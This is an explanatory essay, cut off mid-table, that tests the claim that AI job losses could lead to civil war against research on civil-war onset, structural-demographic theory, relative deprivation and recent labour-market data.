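# Would job losses from AI lead to civil war? What research on the causes of civil war shows

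## What is being claimed, and what counts as a civil war

A civil war is sustained fighting between a state and an organised armed group within it. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) conservatively estimate that civil wars killed 16.2 million people between 1945 and 1999, five times as many as wars between states. Political scientists and economists have spent decades comparing countries where civil wars broke out with countries where they did not, and they still disagree about the causes. Some emphasise grievance, a felt injustice that could move people to act against the state or another group. Others emphasise opportunity, the conditions that let a rebellion start and survive. A third camp holds that grievance matters mainly when it follows ethnic or regional divisions. This dispute is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some analysts warn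 that AI could take enough jobs in rich countries to lead to civil war in one of them.

Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at the RAND think tank, made the argument about the United States in *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In his account, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a versatile system that matches or beats human intelligence, makes lawyers, analysts and programmers redundant. These professionals have money and connections, and they find an audience among workers whose living standards have stagnated for decades. The professionals lead insurrections, and the government sets off a civil war or a revolution by trying to suppress them.

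Without the American particulars, the claim is a chain of five steps:

1. AI displaces many workers, which means that a machine or an AI system now does their jobs.
2. The displaced workers feel wronged.
3. They organise.
4. Some of them take up arms.
5. The fighting lasts, and grows into a war.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. If, for illustration, each step had an even chance once the one before it had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Evidence for an early step is therefore not evidence for the last one. A forecast of mass unemployment is a reason to think people will lose work, and a poll or a surge of votes for a radical party is a reason to think they are angry and perhaps organising. Neither is evidence of how often angry, organised people start shooting, or how often the shooting continues. Much of Heath's evidence about the present-day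 United States concerns the early steps: falling trust in government, mass protests, and graduates in jobs that do not need a degree.

### Where researchers draw the line

Riots and terrorist attacks also kill people, so testing the claim requires a rule for when violence counts as civil war. Three rules are widely used. The first comes from Fearon and Laitin, political scientists at Stanford, who drew up their own list of wars. The second comes from the Correlates of War project, whose lists go back to 1816. Sarkees sets out the project's rules in *The COW Typology of War*, and its *Codebook for Intra state v5.1* (2020) uses the same threshold. The third comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, which produces the most commonly used data set with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Pettersson (2026) gives the current UCDP rules in *UCDP/PRIO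 Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*.

| Definition | Deaths needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon and Laitin | 1,000 over the whole conflict, and 100 a year on average | At least 100 dead on each side, counting civilians whom rebels attack |
| Correlates of War | 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months | Only combatants count; both sides must be able to resist effectively |
| Pettersson, for Uppsala | 25 battle deaths in a calendar year; "war" starts at 1,000 | The group has a name and a stated aim concerning government or territory |

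The other conditions in these definitions exclude several kinds of violence. Requiring 100 dead on each side excludes massacres of people who cannot fight back. Correlates of War used to count civilian deaths in civil wars, because guerrilla wars terrorise civilians, but stopped in 1997 to match its other categories of war. Uppsala excludes spontaneous violence, so a riot does not qualify however many people die in it. *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (Bäckström 2022) describes Uppsala's separate data set on violent political protest. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) argues that scholars have neglected electoral, criminal and terrorist violence in democracies because democracies have less political violence overall. These lesser forms of violence deserve study for their own sake, but they are different outcomes from civil war, and evidence about them does not automatically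 apply to it.

Uppsala's low threshold also includes events that few people would call a war. A single bombing, at Omagh in Northern Ireland in 1998, was enough to meet it. Uppsala also counts deaths by calendar year, so thirty deaths between November and February may fall short of the threshold, even though thirty between June and September would meet it.

Whether the United States has had a civil war this century can depend on which data set's rules a researcher applies to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the fighting that followed. The Uppsala data (UCDP) include an intrastate conflict between the United States and al-Qaida. UCDP's *United States of America* dates its start to the day of the attacks, although all the later fighting took place abroad, in countries such as Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. The data set's "location" column names the government whose rule is in dispute,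 wherever the fighting happens. According to UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plane that hit the Pentagon counts as violence against a state, because the Pentagon is a military installation, while the two that hit the World Trade Center count as one-sided violence against civilians. The Correlates of War rules suggest the opposite answer on civil war, because they exclude civilian deaths and put a state's war against a group outside its borders in a separate "extra-state" category.

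Thresholds also decide where one war stops and the next begins. Uppsala's data show some fighting in Colombia from 1964 through 2013, but it killed 1,000 people in only ten of those years, so the conflict could count as one civil war or several depending on the threshold. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2019), in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, use the case to argue against purely numerical rules. They object that scholars now apply the term "civil war" to anything from 25 deaths in a year to Syria, where more than 400,000 people died. They would instead define civil war by whether someone is violently contesting the government's place as the final authority in the country. When they recoded the wars this way and reran several published studies, the results often weakened or failed to hold. A finding that holds under different definitions therefore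 deserves more trust than one tested on a single list of wars.

### How often civil wars start

By Fearon and Laitin's definition, 127 civil wars began between 1945 and 1999. Their data cover 161 countries, many of which did not exist for the whole period, so they count in country-years (one country observed for one year). Over 6,610 country-years, there were 1.92 onsets (starts of a civil war) per 100 country-years, or roughly one every 52.

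That average is a poor guide to rich countries. Thirteen of the wars were colonial wars of independence. Of the other 114, sub-Saharan Africa had 34, Asia had 33, and the countries that Fearon and Laitin group as "the West" had 2. The claim about AI concerns countries like these, and two wars are far too few to show what sets off a civil war there.

The latest Uppsala figures measure something different from these, although they look alarming in comparison. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports that eight were between states and 57 were within them. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths, including the Russian–Ukrainian war. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) places all 65 in 35 countries, since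 one country can have several conflicts at once. Africa was the worst affected continent and Europe the least, according to the German broadcaster DW. UCDP's country overview, *United States of America*, shows no organised violence on US soil in 2025.

All of these conflicts are in progress, most are small, and many started years ago. The number in progress can rise even when new wars are no more frequent than before. In Fearon and Laitin's data, an average of 2.31 civil wars began each year, with no trend, but only 1.85 ended, so 25 were under way by 1999. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (2014), counted onsets at Uppsala's lower threshold for an earlier period and found 183 between 1960 and 2005, or about four a year.

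### How a study of onset works

Most of the statistical evidence in this field comes from studies that use a table with a row for every country in every year. One column contains a 1 if a civil war began that year and a 0 if none did. Fearon and Laitin also enter 0 when an older war continues. The other columns contain factors that might matter, such as income per head, population or inequality. Researchers often use the previous year's values for these factors, to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of the war for its cause.

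Here are 800 invented country-years with 20 onsets among them:

| Type of country | Country-years | Onsets | Probability of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and unequal | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Poor and more equal | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Rich and unequal | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Rich and more equal | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The unequal countries had 13 onsets in 400 country-years, or 3.25%, and the more equal ones had 7 in 400, or 1.75%. This gap exists only because most of the unequal countries here are also poor. Among poor countries, and among rich ones, inequality makes no difference to the rate of onset. A regression makes this like-for-like comparison across many columns at once, which is what researchers mean when they "control for" income.

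The usual regression for a yes-or-no outcome is the logit, and its results come as odds: the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the invented data a poor country's odds of onset are 4 to 96, or about 0.042, and a rich country's are 1 to 99, or about 0.010. The poor country's odds are therefore about 4.1 times as high. In general the model has the form

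log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of onset in a given row, each x is one of the columns, and the regression estimates a and the b's. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, with everything else held fixed.

When an event is rare, its probability can remain small even after a large increase in its odds. Historically, an average of 1.92 civil wars have begun per 100 country-years. Doubling the odds would raise that rate to about 3.8 per 100.

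### What "predict" can mean

Researchers often write that a factor predicts civil war, but they can mean different things by it. In the weakest sense, they mean that in data already collected, the factor was higher or lower where wars began. Fearon and Laitin use the more accurate word "postdict" for this. Forecasting is harder. Researchers test it by fitting a model to some cases and trying it on others that they held back, as Buhaug and colleagues do with rival measures of inequality. A model can fit the data it was built on and still fail this test, because a regression with enough variables will also fit chance patterns in that data.

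Sometimes, though, the word means that the factor is a cause, so that changing it would change the risk. Good forecasts do not establish that. Members of a poor ethnic group may rebel because they are poor, or they may be poor because an earlier war ruined their region. Buhaug and colleagues found no strong signs that earlier wars explained the link, but they add that it would be useful to policymakers whichever way it ran. That is true for deciding where to send mediators, but the question about AI is what would happen if a new shock hit countries that are now at peace, and the answer depends on which way the link runs. A factor may also be a cause even if it does not help distinguish between countries, because it may be present in almost all of them.

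### Grievance, opportunity and state capacity

The best-known theory of grievance is relative deprivation, which the political scientist Ted Gurr developed around 1970. It holds that frustration, and eventually violence, comes from the gap between what people think they are due and what they get. According to Buhaug and colleagues, a material loss becomes a grievance only if people compare themselves with others, then judge the difference unjust, and then blame it on those who run the state. A programmer who loses her job to an AI system might blame her employer, the company that built the system, or nobody, but Heath's argument depends on her blaming the leaders who backed the technology. Such feelings are very hard to measure across many countries and decades, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common one for economic grievance is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all incomes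 are equal, to 1 (or 100, depending on the scale), when one person has all the income.

Opportunity covers what a rebel needs besides a motive, such as money, weapons, recruits and somewhere to hide. Fearon and Laitin start from the fact that rebels are nearly always much weaker than the government at first, often with only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters. An army that knew who and where they were could destroy them fairly easily. Mountains and a friendly border help them hide. Villages are safer for them than cities because in a village they can find out who informed on them. Recruiting is easier when people have worse alternatives. Economists call what a person gives up by joining, chiefly wages, the opportunity cost. Job loss could therefore add to both motive and opportunity, since a person without work may be angrier and also has less to lose.

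State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, police and fight across its territory. It is closely tied to opportunity, because rebels can hide more easily where policing is weak. To beat an insurgency, a government has to tell rebels from the people they live among without wrecking those people's lives. Fearon and Laitin note that rich, well-equipped armies have failed at this, including the Americans in Vietnam and the British in the early years of the Northern Ireland conflict. Poorer states often cannot stop their own soldiers from looting, which tends to keep a rebellion going. Researchers usually use income per head as a stand-in for capacity, but it is ambiguous because a richer country has better-funded police and soldiers, more roads into remote districts and better-paid alternatives to life as a guerrilla. Fearon and Laitin found it difficult to separate these three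 explanations. They favour police and military strength, but call their evidence for it "not definitive".

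## The case that AI job loss could lead to civil war

Automation has mostly displaced workers without degrees. Heath, writing in Small Wars Journal, puts the American loss at about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007. He thinks AI would be more dangerous because it would displace graduates too. He cites a Pew study in which a fifth of American jobs had "high exposure" to AI, and high earners and graduates were the most exposed. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that sufficiently capable AI could eliminate 300 million jobs worldwide.

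His second premise is that most people are already discontented after decades of stagnating living standards. Americans without degrees now live shorter lives than graduates. This discontent has not threatened the state on its own. Heath thinks this is because ordinary workers lack organisation and money, and because elites can usually contain popular anger as long as they stick together.

The third premise is that AI would split the elite. Professionals who lost their jobs, with their contacts in government, business and the military, could give an angry majority the leadership it lacks.

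Finally, Heath doubts that governments could solve the problem. The rich tend to block redistribution. Restricting university places angers parents, and paying surplus graduates to work for the state is expensive and encourages more people to compete for elite careers. He thinks liberal democracies are especially vulnerable because they are less willing than autocracies to purge or repress rivals. This is debatable, since democracies also give the losers a way to regain power without fighting.

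### The theory behind the argument

Heath takes this reasoning from structural-demographic theory. Jack Goldstone, a sociologist at George Mason University, developed it in the 1980s to explain upheavals such as the English Civil War, and Peter Turchin, who studies cultural evolution, later extended it. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Population outgrows the economy and wages fall behind, which the theory calls popular immiseration. Landowners and employers get richer from cheap labour. More people then have the wealth or education to seek top positions, but the number of positions barely grows, which the theory calls elite overproduction. The wealthy keep their taxes low, so the state runs short of money and loses public trust. After that, a riot, a famine or an assassination can set off a crisis.

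Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, multiply three pressures to get a political stress index, Ψ:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

They calculate the three parts as follows:

- **Mass mobilisation potential** is (1/w) × the share of people in cities × the share aged 20 to 29. Here w is the relative wage: workers' pay divided by GDP per head.
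- **Elite mobilisation potential** is (1/ε) × (e/s). Here e is the elite's share of the population, s is government employees' share of it, and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head. The model assumes that elites divide up everything workers do not get, so ε = (1 − wλ)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force.
- **State fiscal distress** is government debt divided by GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government.

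This example compares an invented country before and after two bad decades. Throughout, 80% of its people live in cities, 15% are in their twenties, half are in the labour force and 10% work for the government.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relative wage (w) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Elite share of population (e) | 10% | 13% |
| Debt as a share of GDP | 100% | 120% |
| Share who distrust the government | 60% | 75% |
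| Mass mobilisation potential | 0.150 | 0.188 |
| Elite mobilisation potential | 0.167 | 0.249 |
| State fiscal distress | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **Political stress index (Ψ)** | **0.015** | **0.042** |

The three parts rise by 25%, 49% and 50%, but the index rises by about 180% because the formula multiplies them. This is why the theory's supporters worry about several moderate problems arriving together. A value of 0.042 means more stress than 0.015, but the index does not convert into a probability of war.

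AI could also lower the index. If AI raised GDP per head by a quarter from the "before" column while wages, debt and everything else stayed the same, the relative wage would fall to 0.64. Mass mobilisation potential would then rise by 25%, even though nobody's pay had fallen. But debt would drop to 80% of GDP, which would exactly cancel that rise. Average elite income would go up from 6 to 6.8 times GDP per head, because owners would keep the extra output. This would lower elite mobilisation potential, and the index would fall by about 12%. Lawyers and programmers could lose their careers without affecting this result, because the formula uses average income across the whole elite.

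In the longer run, Turchin's model predicts that the stress would return, because it assumes that low relative wages let more people climb into the elite. But in that process too many people rise towards a fixed number of positions, whereas Heath describes AI taking positions away from people who already hold them. Heath's argument is a natural extension of Turchin's theory, but the historical evidence for the theory does not test that extension.

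### Did 75% of past societies in this state collapse?

Heath writes that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered "some sort of political collapse", a figure from Turchin's book *End Times* (2023). Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, quotes the original wording: "75 percent of crises ended in revolutions or civil wars (or both)". So "collapse" here includes revolutions, which can succeed without sustained fighting.

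*Ages in Turmoil* (2025), an account of the book in the political magazine Dissident Voice, reports that 60% of the crises led to the end of the state, through conquest or break-up, and that a fifth of the civil wars lasted a century or more. Wars that long took place under dynasties and weak central governments, so it is hard to know what they imply for a modern state.

According to The Human Journey, an educational website, Turchin's analysis drew on roughly 100 of some 300 cases in CrisisDB, a database he built with colleagues. A later version of the database has 168 cases. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) summarises the first study of that version. The researchers found 250 crises by asking historians and searching the literature, then dropped those with too little data. About half of the remaining crises involved some kind of civil war, and only about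 5% ended in what the study counts as collapse.

Even that 75% figure applies only to societies in crisis. The researchers defined a crisis as a period when signs of unrest, institutional decline or instability were rising compared with roughly the previous fifty years. They looked for near misses as well as disasters, but a country where wages stagnated, graduates competed for too few jobs and nothing much happened would probably not be in the data. Heath needs to know what happens to societies with stagnant wages and surplus elites, including the ones that stayed calm.

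The figure also lacks a comparison group. The median crisis in the database lasted 22 years. Fearon and Laitin found an average post-war rate of 1.92 civil war onsets per 100 country-years. At that rate, a country would have about a 35% chance of at least one civil war in 22 years, if the risk were the same every year. The comparison is rough, since the two data sets define civil war differently and the real risk is concentrated in poor countries, but it makes "about half" look less extraordinary.

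Some of the cases are also remote from the present. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the public listing of the data, includes the thirteenth-century abandonment of Cahokia, a Native American settlement, to which floods and droughts may have contributed. The coders recorded no civil war there, and they marked civil war as unknown for the Classic Maya collapse. FJehn dates the cases from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, so they include almost no rich democracies with welfare states.

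Turchin's own group has since become more cautious about outcomes. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025), including Turchin, analysed the 168 cases and found that the consequences varied widely, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable. They concluded that there is no "typical" crisis. *Crises Averted*, which Turchin also co-wrote, says that the theory does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be. It examines four societies that escaped the worst through reform: early Republican Rome, England and Russia in the nineteenth century, and the United States in the Progressive Era. If the theory cannot predict whether a crisis will lead to a palace coup or a civil war, it cannot support a forecast of civil war in particular, even if it is right about rising pressure.

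### The 2010 forecast

The best evidence for the theory's relevance today is Turchin's 2010 forecast in *Nature* that instability in the United States and western Europe would rise over the next decade and peak around 2020. The forecast was bold because unrest in these countries had been falling for decades.

Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of news reports running to 2018. They counted peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. Both increased about tenfold in the United States after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and France, Italy and Spain also saw increases. The following years also seemed to fit the forecast. In September 2020, Goldstone and Turchin predicted in *Welcome To The ‘Turbulent Twenties’* that almost any result of that autumn's American election would bring popular protests on a scale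 not seen this century. On 6 January 2021, a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

Turchin correctly predicted that the United States would become more turbulent, when many people expected the opposite, but he was right about protest in particular. Turchin and Korotayev left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are rare or absent in mature Western democracies. That rarity is itself relevant to the risk of civil war. The unrest was also less violent than in the 1960s, when riots dominated. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots.

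It is also unclear how much the success supports this particular theory, since it is only one correct forecast about one decade. The researchers had built models only for the United States and Britain, yet unrest rose at about the same time in all five countries. The same structural pressures may have been at work in all of them, or something else may have affected them all, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Turchin also had a second reason to expect trouble around 2020, a fifty-year cycle of American violence that is not part of structural-demographic theory.

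Scholars have been slow to adopt the theory. Goldstone, who says he is "anything but an objective reviewer", attributes this to loyalty to rival models, historians' suspicion of any theory that covers both medieval Muscovy and modern Egypt, and the failure of earlier grand theories such as Marxism. Turchin and Korotayev concede that the earliest tests were partly circular because they used the same data as was used to build the theory, though they say most later tests used new data. FJehn found no support in CrisisDB for the cyclical view of history. If societies really moved through such cycles, major crises should tend to end them, but often they did not. In October 2026 the French journalist Pascal Riché reported sociologists' objections to the elite-overproduction thesis. His article, which is listed on Turchin's website, ran under a headline saying that the thesis misses why young people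 are angry.

Another difficulty for the theory is that, by Goldstone and Turchin's own account, the Great Depression did not raise their indicators of political instability in the United States, which they call "contrary to expectations". If unemployment on that scale did not raise them, then job loss alone is not enough to cause instability, even by the theory's own measures, and the response of political leaders must matter a great deal.

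### Why losing a career might make people violent

While structural-demographic theory describes whole societies, Gurr's theory of relative deprivation tries to explain the individuals in them. In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), he distinguished three ways the gap between what people expect and what they can get may widen. Their prospects can fall while their expectations stay the same, their expectations can rise while their prospects stay the same, or both can rise together until prospects suddenly drop.

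AI could produce the first kind in a fifty-year-old lawyer who loses her practice, and the third in a student who trains for a well-paid profession that disappears before he graduates. Neither has to be poor. The lawyer may still earn more than most people, but she compares her income with what she thought she had secured. This is the best reason to take Heath's focus on professionals seriously, because a theory based on absolute poverty would predict they would be the last to rebel.

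Gurr also thought that the form of violence depends on who feels deprived. Deprivation tends to produce riots and other loosely organised turmoil when only the masses feel it, and plots and coups when only elites do. He expected large-scale internal war when both groups feel it intensely. Heath's scenario also involves both groups, with AI adding an aggrieved elite to an already unhappy population.

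But Gurr thought deprivation leads to war only under certain conditions. People have to blame the political system and believe that violence is justified and useful. Even then, the outcome depends on how the rebels' organisation and force compare with the government's. The theory of grievance therefore already includes much of what its critics emphasise, and the disagreement is mainly about which factor matters most.

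Terrorism researchers have developed a version of the grievance argument specific to AI. They argue that AI creates an "accountability gap" because it often causes harm that no identifiable person decided to cause. When a firm automates a department, or an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, the people harmed may find nobody to hold responsible. AI also spreads faster than courts, unions and retraining schemes can adapt, so people may conclude that they have no legitimate way to get redress. Some then attack visible, accessible targets, such as executives, researchers, data centres and the local politicians who approve them.

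Job loss is one of the grievances in this account, alongside state surveillance, military uses of AI, fear of human extinction and harm from chatbots. Its proponents acknowledge the objection that hundreds of millions of people have such worries but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. They reply that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient, and they do not claim to predict how much of it there will be.

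The accountability gap may, however, make civil war less likely. A rebellion needs many people to agree that the state is their enemy. If AI makes blame harder to assign, people could spread their anger across companies, managers and nearby buildings. That would be dangerous for the people targeted, but it would make a war against the government harder to organise.

### Who actually predicts civil war?

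Heath comes closest, and even he writes that AI "could" trigger civil war or revolution. He gives no probability and no date.

Goldstone and Turchin are at least as pessimistic about the United States, but not because of AI. Goldstone's 2023 review describes a high risk of "major conflict or collapse" and mentions AI only as something that will help companies avoid unions. More recently, in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Professor Goldstone*, he argued that government debt, surplus elites and mass grievances are all present, and may be the early signs of a revolutionary era. Turchin concluded in *End Times* that it was too late to avert the current crisis, but he later argued in *New Scientist* that societies have become more resilient as their institutions have grown more complex. Goldstone disagrees, citing Germany in 1934, Chile in 1973, Iran in 1979, the Soviet Union in 1991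 and Ukraine in 2014. These examples show that modern states can fall, but they involved dictatorship, coup, revolution and dissolution, any of which can happen without a civil war, and none of these states was a long-established rich democracy.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects organised conflict. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises scenarios in which people passively let AI take over their societies. He imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing a resistance movement of people it has displaced. Like Heath, he notes that highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. But his examples of resistance so far are strikes, collective bargaining, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. He also thinks the European Union may absorb the shock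 better than the United States because its employment protection and social security are stronger.

The risk-analysis firm RANE is more confident than any of them that there will be violence, but it expects violence on a much smaller scale. It forecasts sabotage of AI infrastructure and, eventually, an attempt to assassinate someone because of their links to AI, but considers mass-casualty attacks unlikely. It also expects anti-AI radicals to work alone or in small, decentralised cells, partly because this makes them harder for the police to find. Working this way would also make it very difficult for them to fight an army. If RANE is right, the violence would be terrorism and would not become civil war, because the radicals would lack organisation, the third step between job loss and civil war.

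### What AI has done to jobs so far

This case assumes that AI displaces professionals in large numbers. By the middle of 2026, it had not visibly done so in the United States. In July, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, published a synthesis of 18 months of the company's research, in which he found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, *Fortune*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades.

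Those totals could hide losses in particular occupations, so McCrory also compared workers by the share of their job that people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate. Unemployment had not risen faster among the most exposed workers, as it should have if AI were replacing people. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. He found no job in the US Labor Department's classification of occupations for which Claude handled every task, and complex work still needed people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

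Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much gloomier. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In an American labour force of about 170 million, that would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people than in June 2026. In January 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid workers, but in May he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he again raised the possibility of significant, enduring job loss, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

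The five-year window of Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so McCrory's data do not refute it, despite the headline. They do show that the job losses Amodei predicted had not begun on a scale that unemployment statistics could detect. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027. His forecast covers one year and one country, and he works for a company with a stake in how the public sees AI, though Amodei, his boss, had the same stake when he gave his warnings.

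Unemployment may also be the wrong measure for testing Heath's first premise. A lawyer who loses her practice and takes a job in a shop would not raise the unemployment rate, nor would a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but drives a delivery van. Yet both would count as frustrated elites in structural-demographic theory and would feel deprived in Gurr's sense. A better test would follow the pay and careers of graduates in occupations exposed to AI over several years.

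People could also become angry about AI before it causes job losses. Jedlička points out that the true cause of a layoff may matter less politically than whom the public holds responsible. If companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, people may resent AI and the politicians who promoted it, whatever the labour statistics show. This resentment could be enough to cause mass protests or change elections. Heath's argument, however, depends on professionals actually losing their positions and becoming rebel leaders, and as of mid-2026 the data showed little sign of such losses.

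## The case that opportunity, not grievance, explains where civil wars start

Even if AI put large numbers of professionals out of work and left them furious, many researchers who study civil war would still not expect one. They accept that rebels have grievances, but argue that anger is a poor guide to where wars start, because almost every country has plenty of aggrieved people and very few have a civil war. They think countries differ more in how easily a rebellion can survive than in how aggrieved their people are.

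Fearon and Laitin base their case for opportunity on how few rebels it takes to sustain a civil war. They think that, in the right conditions, 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a long and destructive war going. Two thousand guerrillas would be one person in 10,000 in a country of 20 million, and about one in 170,000 in the United States. Almost any large population contains that many people with an intense grievance, whatever the average person feels, so a lack of aggrieved people is unlikely to explain why most peaceful countries are at peace.

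The guerrillas do not have to be popular either, because fear can keep their neighbours from informing on them. Ethnic rebels often use extreme violence against members of their own group to create that fear. A foreign observer may mistake the resulting silence for support.

Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands held their colonies for many years before the Second World War with fairly little active rebellion. After the war they faced 13 anticolonial wars. Fearon and Laitin point out that the colonial powers had not suddenly become more oppressive. Colonised people had good reasons to rebel all along, but their chances improved because the world war had weakened the colonial powers and the new United Nations system supported independence movements.

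### Which countries had civil wars

Fearon and Laitin's most important result, from data on 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, is that each $1,000 less in annual income per head, in 1985 dollars, goes with 41% higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. (The regression coefficient is −0.344 per $1,000, and e to the power 0.344 is 1.41.) With everything else at its median, a country at the 10th percentile of income ($573 a head) had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within ten years. The chance was 11% at the median income ($1,995) and 1% at the 90th percentile ($9,505). American prices have roughly tripled since 1985, but even after adjusting for that, $9,505 is well below the income per head of today's richest countries.

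The pattern also holds outside the West. Among the countries of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, most of them former colonies, $1,000 less income per person went with 34% higher odds of civil war.

Several other conditions also raised the risk:

| Condition | Comparison | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | About half the country, against none | 13.2% against 6.5% over ten years |
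| Population | 56.3 million, against 1.4 million | 16.4% against 6.4% over ten years |
| Oil | At least a third of export revenue from fuel, against less | 21% against 10% over ten years |
| New state | First two years of independence, against later years | Odds 5.25 times as high |
| Political instability | A large change in the political system in the past three years, against none | Odds 67% higher |
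| Part-democracy | A mix of democratic and autocratic features, against full autocracy | Odds 68% higher |

Fearon and Laitin see nearly all of these as signs that the state is weak or that rebels can hide. A new state has lost the backing of the imperial army, and its own army is untested. A government that mixes democracy with autocracy is often stuck between rival factions and cannot act decisively against a rebellion. Oil lets rulers raise money without building the bureaucracy they would need to tax people, so an oil exporter tends to have a weaker state than other countries at the same income level.

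The index that Fearon and Laitin used may rate a country as less democratic, or less autocratic, because violence has already begun there. Some of the apparent effect of part-democracy could therefore reflect the early stage of the war itself.

The income estimates imply that a recession would add little to a rich country's risk of civil war. If a country at the 90th percentile of income lost $1,000 a head, more than a tenth of its income, its ten-year risk would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. It would have to lose nearly four-fifths of its income to face the median country's risk of 11%. But these estimates come mostly from comparing rich countries with poor ones, and a rich country that lost income would still differ from one that was always poor, because it would keep its roads, courts and police records.

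Fearon and Laitin also compared each country only with itself at other times, which is closer to the question about AI. The result depended on whether they measured income in dollars or in logarithms, which treat a 10% fall as the same size of change in any country. With dollars, the effect of income was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.16). With logarithms, it was as large as before (p = 0.02). The p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if income made no difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

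The median country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which by these estimates should have cut its odds of civil war by about 35%. Yet civil wars kept starting at about the same rate. Fearon and Laitin conjecture that this happened because small arms became easier to get, knowledge of guerrilla methods spread, or a group of countries stayed poor while others grew.

### How the measures of grievance performed

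Fearon and Laitin found that democracies did not have fewer civil wars than other countries with similar incomes. If grievance determined where wars start, they should have had fewer, because voters can remove a government they dislike. Respect for civil liberties made no clear difference either, and neither did discrimination against minority languages and religions. The finding on democracy counts against Heath's view that liberal democracies are especially vulnerable, but democracy by itself may not protect a country either.

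More ethnically diverse countries had more civil wars, but they were also poorer, and the relationship disappeared when Fearon and Laitin controlled for income. A diverse country at the 80th percentile of income had about a 5% chance of civil war in the next five years, while a much more homogeneous country at the 20th percentile had a 15% chance. Among the richest fifth of countries, the risk was close to zero whatever the ethnic mix.

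Economic inequality is the grievance closest to the AI argument. Fearon and Laitin found that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was not close to statistically significant, whether they tested it alone or with other factors. But they had inequality figures for only 108 countries and estimated missing years from other years, and random errors in a measure tend to hide its relationships with other things. They therefore conclude only that there appears to be no powerful relationship across countries, so a modest one is still possible. The Gini coefficient also misses inequality between ethnic groups or regions, which researchers in the third camp measure directly.

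### Rebellion as an expensive undertaking

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, economists at Oxford, came to a similar view by considering what a rebel army costs. In *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), they studied wars from 1960 to 1999 and found that inequality, a lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions explained little about where the wars started, while economic variables explained considerably more. In early drafts they took this as evidence that rebels were greedy. Later they argued that the economic variables showed where people could pay for and staff a rebellion, whatever the rebels wanted.

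Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) took the idea further in *Beyond greed and grievance*. They propose the "feasibility hypothesis", which holds that a rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily feasible. On this view, what the rebels are fighting for hardly matters. If the conditions are right, some leader will take advantage of them, who may be a nationalist, a religious zealot or a bandit.

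Collier and colleagues illustrate the cost of rebellion with the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka and spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year. Britain's Conservative Party, then the main opposition party in a far richer country, spent about $50 million. The researchers conclude that political protest does not naturally grow into rebellion, because rebellion needs far more money. This is a serious problem for the argument that professionals displaced by AI would move from organising to taking up arms. They might have enough money for a campaign group or a political party but nowhere near enough to support an army.

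The 2009 study covers five-year periods from 1965 to 2004. It uses an updated version of the Correlates of War list, and the main regression includes 71 wars in 172 countries. A country with average characteristics had a 4.6% risk of civil war in five years. Changing one characteristic at a time gives these estimates:

| Change to the average country | Five-year risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
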